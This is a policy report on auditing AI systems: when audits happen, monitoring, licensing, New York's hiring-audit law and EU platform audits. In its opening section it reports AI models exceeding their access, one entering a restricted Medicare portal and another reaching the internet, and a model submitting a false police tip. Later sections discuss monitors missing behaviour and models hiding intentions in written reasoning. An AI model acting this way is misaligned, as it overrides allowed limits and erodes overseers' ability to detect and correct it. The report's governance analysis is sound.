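On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, nevertheless called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages later revealed delays by the government too.

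In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had been on the market since the previous year, so even a perfect audit before its launch would have missed this incident, unless the auditors had foreseen it.

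On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because an unreleased research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These cases support the premise that harm can precede an audit, though the harm here was fairly small. They give weaker support for replacing audits with another scheduled check. Much of the trouble in the Medicare and police cases came from the delay before the affected government body heard anything. A company may have noticed the problem late, which better monitoring helps prevent, or noticed it and said nothing, which a legal duty to report helps prevent.

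An auditor might also have had no reason to look at these models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses severe risks, covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An audit that used this document as its criterion would have left out some internal uses.

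The earlier check did not always work better, either. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained to work on long tasks. It reported that limited use by the company's own staff had exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations, which it could not have written beforehand because it didn't know what to test for.

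### How far AI moves between audits

Even a well-timed audit may not stay useful for long, because models are improving quickly. The research organisation METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's mostly software tasks, the time horizon of leading models now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

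If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months. That is about 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly tenfold growth.

| Time between audits | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

If an auditor examines a company's best model one January, when it can do tasks that take a person three hours, the company's best model the following January may do tasks that take thirty. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. On METR's figures, the time horizon roughly triples in six months. The company also has to revise a report whenever further training changes what the model can do, and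 this requirement matters more than the six-month schedule.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which gives only a 3.3-fold rise a year. For models since 2023, it estimated 131 days, which gives about a sevenfold rise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error in the latest doubling time, which gives the tenfold figure, would put the yearly rise between about eightfold and thirteenfold.

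A tenfold rise is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A longer time horizon also doesn't make a model more dangerous by the same factor, though there is some connection. OpenAI's July report says that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take actions that nobody wanted.

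Audit criteria also go out of date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. METR estimated in January that GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, had a time horizon of under four minutes. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. An auditor could have checked OpenAI against the old framework every week and still missed risks that the framework's writers had not considered.

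The pace argument applies mainly to the companies building the most advanced models. The benefit agency's fraud model stays the same until the vendor issues a new version or a manager moves the cut-off, so those events should trigger a new audit. At the current rate measured by METR, auditing a leading developer every time its models' time horizon doubles would mean three or four audits a year. That may be too many if each is to be thorough, since Raji and colleagues describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". By the time a two-month audit is finished, the newest models have a time horizon about 50% longer than the models it examined.

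### What a late audit can still do

People may behave better because they expect an audit, even one that happens after the event. Benjamin Olken tested this on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007). Some villages learned before building began that government auditors were certain to examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4 per cent. Engineers then dug up samples of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points.

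Village officials building a road are in a very different position from engineers training a model, and an audit can deter only behaviour that people control. It would not have stopped an accident that nobody at OpenAI foresaw, but it might well discourage a vendor from choosing a label it couldn't defend, or a manager from lowering a cut-off to keep staff busy. An audit also deters people only if the auditor has a fair chance of finding the problem, which requires access and good records.

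Late audits also help people get redress. If a clerical error stopped one person's payments, a later audit can identify everyone else it affected, including people who never thought to complain. Prior approval can't do this because it happens before anyone has been harmed.

Some problems arise only once people use the system. Nobody at the vendor designed the agency's habit of stopping payments first and checking later. That habit began in July, so an auditor who examined only the finished fraud model in April could not have observed it. Raji and colleagues warn that developers picture an idealised version of their system, and report that researchers have found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and web journalism.

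Audits do not have to come late. Companies' safety policies commonly require evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards, and set conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This was OpenAI's own judgement, not an external audit, but it shows that a check before release can delay a valuable product.

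Outsiders can also work inside a laboratory between releases. In October 2026, METR was given a high degree of access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. The assessment was timely, but readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind it.

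### Approval before release

Some lawyers want governments to make developers justify a system before it reaches the public. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would require developers of high-risk systems to obtain a licence by showing that their system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction.

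The main advantage of licensing is that it reverses the burden of proof. If an auditor can't tell whether the fraud model discriminates, the agency keeps using it, whereas a licensing body with the same doubt would stop the agency from starting. The vendor would have had to defend its use of stopped payments as a stand-in for fraud while it could still choose another measure, and any missing evidence would have counted against the vendor.

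A licensing body for AI still has to rely on tests, which have the same limits as any test of a finished program. Drug trials can miss rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. A licensing body would need to monitor AI systems in the same way, so licensing would still depend on the late checks it was supposed to replace.

AI also differs from drugs in ways that make approval harder. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) lists several for the most advanced models: the product a regulator would approve is difficult to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks may spread from one system to another, and several organisations may share in developing and deploying a model. A pill has the same ingredients a year after approval, whereas the vendor replaced the fraud model after two months of use. If every new version needed approval,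 a vendor would have to wait for permission to fix a harmful bug. Small changes could be exempted, but someone would then have to check afterwards that they were small.

Licensing also requires a standard. OpenAI has proposed that AI developers show their safeguards work before building systems beyond agreed levels of ability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. But the proposal does not define the threshold or the conditions for passing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Without a defined standard, an early check has the same defect as an audit without a criterion.

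### Conformity assessment

The European Union has chosen a milder form of prior approval. Before a company may sell a high-risk AI system there, it has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the requirements of the AI Act. According to Verma and colleagues, the company signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and attaches the CE mark.

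Independent organisations called notified bodies assess some of these systems. Verma and colleagues say in one place that notified bodies may act "in certain cases", but elsewhere that they are responsible for evaluating systems in a long list of fields, including welfare, employment and education. Article 43 of the Act supports the narrower claim. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including decisions about welfare benefits, the provider assesses its own system. The main exception is biometric systems, but even there a provider that follows approved standards can usually assess its own system.

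So the check on the fraud model would come early, but the vendor would be checking its own work, which does not meet the definition of an audit. The check could still do some good, since the vendor would have to produce documents that a regulator could later demand. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The vendor would initially judge whether version 1.3 was such a modification, and a later audit could find that it had judged wrongly.

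### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to explain why it believes each claim, so a reviewer can challenge a weak step without having to work out the whole problem alone. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, said developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI has since started to require safety cases, as well as a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it moves from staff use to release.

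This comes earlier than any check on a finished model and would apply to systems that the company never releases. But OpenAI calls the full safety case "an aspirational north star" and admits that making one as rigorous for AI as for aircraft will be hard, since each new level of ability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

Even in aviation, a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found the aircraft's safety case full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and the firm hired as independent adviser had not challenged them properly. A safety argument made early needs critical review as much as a report written late does, and an external auditor could provide that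 review.

### Continuous monitoring

Accountants use the term continuous auditing for software that tests transactions as they happen and flags unusual ones. Applied to AI, this would largely remove the objection that audits are too slow. In August OpenAI announced monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By November the company also had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

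An hour is a great improvement on 84 days, but it is counted only from when the monitor detects something, and the monitor can miss kinds of behaviour its designers did not expect. Some monitoring relies on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, which isn't always an accurate account of why it acts. OpenAI says it has designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

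False alarms may be the more common problem. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. It would raise 1,000 false alarms a day, and staff who spent half an hour on each would need 500 hours to review them. They would soon be under pressure to raise the threshold or dismiss alerts quickly.

OpenAI's alerts also go to its own safety, security and research teams, so the monitoring is not in itself an audit. An outside auditor could check the monitoring without watching every session, for example by having a test agent attempt something forbidden and measuring how long the company takes to notice. The auditor could also check whether staff paused the run each time an alert went unexplained for half an hour. Continuous monitoring would then catch incidents, while periodic audits would establish whether the monitoring works.

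### Do audits crowd out stricter rules?

Better timing would not answer the AI Now Institute's more fundamental objection that audits, impact assessments and data-access rules draw attention away from structural measures, such as outright limits on what companies may do. Audits regulate procedure, so companies can treat them as a cost of doing business. The technology industry has helped design audits and sells them as a service. There is also no agreement on which harms auditors should look for, so companies can direct an audit to the issues that threaten them least.

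A system that nobody should have built can also pass every audit. AI Now quotes Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who worry that people will stop asking whether a system would be just "even if a system executes its task perfectly". The council bought a model to score benefit claimants for fraud. An auditor can tell the council whether the scores are accurate and whether staff use them properly, but those findings don't settle whether the council should score poor people this way at all.

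AI Now's evidence that audits displace stricter rules is mostly about companies' motives. It reports, for example, that a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. This shows that some companies would like audits to replace limits, but not that legislators would have passed the limits if audits had not been available. A legislature can also adopt both, as the EU's AI Act does by banning some uses of AI and requiring assessments for others.

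AI Now makes an exception for narrower inspections, such as regulators' examinations of the travel site Trivago's algorithms and Clearview AI's facial recognition system. In these cases, regulators had clear objectives and checked whether a company had broken a stated standard. The exception suggests that the problem is vague audits with no consequences, and that a strict rule would make audits more useful by giving auditors the criterion they often lack.

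Strict rules also need someone to check compliance. The council could set a limit of the kind AI Now favours, such as barring the agency from stopping any payment until a caseworker has spoken to the claimant. That rule would have protected this claimant before any auditor arrived, whatever the model's output about her. But a busy office could start skipping the calls within a month, and the council would probably not find out until somebody compared the phone records with the list of stopped payments.

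## What required and promised audits have shown in practice

If the council hires an outside auditor to make that comparison every year, councillors will have to decide how much they can conclude from the auditor's opinion. New York City has required a kind of audit for hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Six large AI companies have now promised to hire auditors too. These audits differ greatly in what they establish, even when their publishers use the same words.

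### How to read an audit opinion

Before renewing its contract, the council asks the vendor for evidence that it manages the fraud model well. The vendor sends a two-page letter in which an accounting firm says it found nothing to suggest that, as of 30 June, the vendor's process for approving model changes departed from the vendor's own policy. On its website, the vendor calls the model "independently audited".

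A careful reader could get the following from the letter and a few questions to the vendor:

| What to look for | What the reader finds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The firm examined how the vendor approves changes | Whether the model flags honest claimants |
| Criterion | The vendor's own policy | Whether the policy is any good |
| Evidence seen | The policy and interviews with two managers | Whether engineers followed the policy |
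| Level of assurance | Limited | Whether more work would have turned up problems |
| Who paid | The vendor, which had also hired the firm to help write the policy | Whether the firm would criticise its own advice |
| What was withheld | An appendix listing exceptions | How many changes skipped approval |

The letter may be entirely accurate, but it doesn't cover version 1.3 of the model, which the vendor released in August and the agency now uses.

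Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about two of these problems. Customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system, and a firm that helped to design the controls may not judge them objectively. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so stricter standards for auditors could bring her company business. Her warnings are still sound, and a buyer can check both points by asking the vendor what the audit covered and whether the auditor helped to design the controls.

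Readers of an audit report can find it hard to judge the evidence the auditor saw. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's own analysis of sabotage risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that, to protect sensitive material, METR relied mainly on responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. That can be a reasonable compromise, but by the accountants' rule of thumb, such responses are weaker evidence than material the auditor has examined directly.

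Withheld material matters most when an audit's conclusion depends on it. Readers can't judge redacted text, but the auditor can at least tell them whether the conclusion would hold without it. METR secured the right to tell readers this in its later assessment of Anthropic's research.

### Auditing the model, the controls or the people in charge

To interpret an audit's scope correctly, readers also need to know what kind of thing the auditor examined. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a company building advanced AI could audit itself, and an audit at one level cannot replace an audit at another.

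A model-level audit examines what the model can do and whether its safeguards work, for example by trying to get dangerous instructions past a chatbot's filter. A system-level audit examines the controls around the model, such as who can reach an unreleased version, whether monitoring raises alerts, and how quickly staff respond. A governance-level audit examines who decides to release a model, what information they have, and whether anyone can overrule them.

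An audit of controls does not measure the risk those controls have to contain. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring detects 95 per cent of successful attempts to get past the chatbot's safeguards. The monitoring would miss one attempt if 20 succeeded in a month and 1,000 if 20,000 did, but the auditor would report 95 per cent either way. Someone has to test the model to find out how often attempts succeed.

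An audit of governance does not show that the controls work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, which could have reassured an auditor who read nothing else, but attackers exploited known security flaws that the company had left unpatched.

A model can pass every test even if its weights are stored on a poorly protected server. Model tests also go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards and, according to METR's figures, models improve very quickly. Yearly audits are better suited to decision-making structures, which change less often.

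Companies also have to choose between staff auditors and an outside firm. Staff auditors know the organisation and can see secrets without sending them outside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may know less about the technology, and the company may hesitate to show it everything. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief auditor inside the company who reports to the board and brings in specialists for particular audits. The British bank Monzo started with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

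This proposal has not been tried at an AI company, but it addresses a real gap. Leading developers already commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether a whole company follows its own safety framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for that kind of assurance and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who does the checking.

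### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the longest public record of compulsory AI audits. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless they "ensure a bias audit was done and provide required notices", according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

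The auditor compares how a tool treats people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

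Local Law 144 doesn't adopt that rule or any other limit. An employer whose tool advances men ten times as often as women complies by publishing the figures, though it may break other laws. Because the law sets no pass mark, it arguably requires a published measurement more than an audit. Cen and Alur point out that the law also leaves the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

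Employers have even more freedom, because they decide whether the law applies to them. Two companies can use the same software and only one may need an audit, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how many employers had posted the required documents. In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

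| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report has complied with the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the report where nobody can find it, or may be breaking the law. Nobody can therefore conclude that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

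Most of the sampled companies had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The method also missed notices that employers send only after someone applies. Neither limitation accounts for the basic problem that the city had no list of employers using these tools.

Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some employers paid for audits and then kept them private, even though Local Law 144 covered their tools. Publishing a low impact ratio could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. Such a case can cost an employer far more than a single violation of the law, for which the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year.

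Published reports therefore probably overrepresent favorable results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in the companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching. The employer didn't answer when the researchers asked about the report, and may have removed it only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

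### What the published audits measured

A team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities later gathered every published audit it could find. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analyses 116 audits from 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it appears to, because a single audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be counted.

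The larger problem is that the ratios may not show how a tool treats an employer's real applicants. The law lets auditors pool data from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit with data from few or none of its own applicants. When too little real data exists, auditors may use test data, as they did in 16 per cent of the reports. In one case, the auditor used a programming function to generate random scores for invented applicants. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

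For tools that score candidates, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median of everyone assessed. Employers rarely want half their applicants, so this measure can hide large differences among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

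Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. In 83 per cent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference those applicants could make. Suppose *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group advanced, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between two extremes, in which the tool advanced none of them or all of them:

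*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

If the earlier example, in which 40 of 100 women advanced, also included 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.6. If the men's rate stayed at 0.5, the impact ratio could range from 0.53 to 1.2, although the published figure is 0.8.

On this calculation, 70 per cent of the true impact ratios could be below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which the researchers say is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. The true figure is unknown, so readers should treat a published ratio just above 0.8 with caution.

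Checking whether a tool had improved from one year to the next was also hard. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors had posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one. The researchers recommend that employers keep every past audit online and send each new one to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place.

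### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective" from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints, but these seldom reached it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never got to the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

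The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. One company could account for several of these violations. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

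All 32 companies the department checked came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the ACLU, of employers that had published audits. Its review therefore covered only employers that had made an effort to comply and left out those that had posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But its hotline misdirected most test calls and its review covered only companies with published audits, so it was unlikely to detect such non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had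 thought the law gave it no such power.

Timko and Schmidt's account appears on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits. DCI produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including every report in which they noticed unexplained identical results for what seemed to be the same tools. The account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures, but both DCI and law firms that advise employers on enforcement benefit if employers expect it to become stricter.

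Enforcement may now be getting stricter. The department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who built a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Penalties under Local Law 144 would be better evidence of stricter enforcement than a warning from a law firm that defends companies in such cases.

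### Europe's yearly platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and regulators publish a list of them, so a company can't decide for itself that the law doesn't cover it. Each company pays for an independent audit every year. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

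To keep auditors independent, the law also bars any auditor that has, in the previous 12 months, sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited, and it bars fees that depend on the result. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor. It also publishes the report and may remove confidential information first, though regulators receive the full version.

Critics identified weaknesses before the first reports appeared in November 2024. In *Taming the Few* (2021), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that auditors who depend on a few very large clients could become too sympathetic to them. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann expected traditional audit firms to dominate the work and feared that their standard methods, subcontracting and tight deadlines would weaken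 more ambitious ways of examining algorithms.

These were forecasts, and a reader can test them against the reports by looking at what the auditors did, especially the criterion they applied. Part of the law requires platforms to assess risks such as harm to children and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A positive opinion on that duty means the auditor judged that the platform had assessed the risks and responded adequately, but the platform may still be unsafe for children.

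### Which audits led to change

Older studies had already found that audits often change nothing. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, publication of the main findings, and a role for the people a system is most likely to harm. They also wanted a way to evaluate and possibly accredit auditors.

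New York City had already passed Local Law 144 when that study appeared. The law made independent audits compulsory and required employers to publish a summary, but it did not set a clearly defined standard. An applicant who finds an impact ratio of 0.7 on an employer's website learns that something may be wrong, but without such a standard the city can't penalise the employer under the law for that figure.

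*AI Auditing* (Birhane et al., 2024) compared audits by regulators, journalists, academics, civil society groups, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. An audit's effect depended on its design and institutional setting as well as its technical quality. *Gender Shades* fits this finding because it named companies, used an easily understood measure and had a follow-up audit. These features gave it leverage that Facebook's civil rights auditors lacked, despite their inside access.

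Both studies came before most of the reports required by law, but they are still useful for judging new schemes. A new scheme can be checked for a standard, a published result, and someone with the power to act on that result.

### Audit-washing

An audit can do harm if people believe it shows more than it does. In their German Marshall Fund paper, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call this audit-washing, after greenwashing. A company does this when it uses an inadequate or ill-defined audit to give false assurance that it meets legal or ethical standards, getting credit for being accountable without doing what accountability requires.

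Gerchick and colleagues found that one New York audit used only test data, yet its dashboard marked every result green for "clear". A software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

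Audit-washing can happen without lies or bad intentions. The law never required companies to prove that their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, but some news reports said it did when it took effect. An employer that posted its figures without comment could have benefited from the misunderstanding without making any false claim. The accounting firm's letter about the fraud model becomes audit-washing when the vendor reduces a narrow finding about change approvals to the words "independently audited".

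Better drafting is part of the remedy. An auditor can state on the first page what the audit didn't cover and forbid the client to quote the conclusion without that statement. A council can refuse an auditor's certificate unless the vendor also hands over the full report.

### State laws and a federal draft

American states have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable models, but only Illinois requires outside audits. Its law, passed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The first results are still more than a year away.

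Neither California's SB 53 nor New York State's RAISE Act requires developers to hire an independent auditor. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

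They could still make audits easier. An auditor can check a developer's conduct against its published framework and compare the company's account with incident reports. California also requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. But the company writes the framework, so an auditor who finds that it has kept every promise in a weak one has learned little about whether its models are safe, as happened with the vendor's change policy.

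Congress has not settled the matter nationally. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, has a subtitle on "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections". The draft imposes no duties, and any part of it could still change or be dropped.

### The White House accord

For now, the federal government relies on promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. It commits them to monitoring risks, setting up internal controls and bringing in outsiders to assess whether those controls work. In early December they agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Stan lists them:

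| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

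The commitments are voluntary. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, and the commitments set no date for the auditor to finish. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work without settled standards or help write the standards it will later apply. An early start could be useful if it lets auditors tell companies which proposed standards are too vague to check, but then someone else should probably judge whether the company meets them.

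Desai objects that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. The accord also seems to call mainly for what Gomez and colleagues would class as a system-level audit. Such an audit, even if thorough, would show whether a company's controls work but not how dangerous its models are.

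The task force has little power to require more because it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its chair, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body could supply the missing definitions quickly because its members know the technology, but they would also be writing the criteria for their own audits.

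Of the bodies in the accord, the board committees come closest to an accountability forum, because they can question managers and in principle replace them. But the committees answer to the company, and the public may never see what the auditors told them. The promises will be easier to judge once the public knows what each auditor was hired to examine and whether the company has to publish the findings.

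### Evaluators inside the companies

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies to confirm the slowdown. He wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, Krywko reports.

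Embedding evaluators in AI companies would solve some of the problems that limit other audits. They could watch a training run begin, ask an engineer why a test was dropped, and notice a model in internal use long before its release. A slowdown in AI development would be especially hard to verify from outside, because a company could stop releasing better models while continuing to build them.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He worries that evaluators who get a desk and a badge, and join staff for Friday drinks, will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor who also directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could reduce the danger by rotating evaluators and barring them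 from taking jobs there for some time afterwards, though with rotation evaluators would lose some of the familiarity that makes embedding useful.

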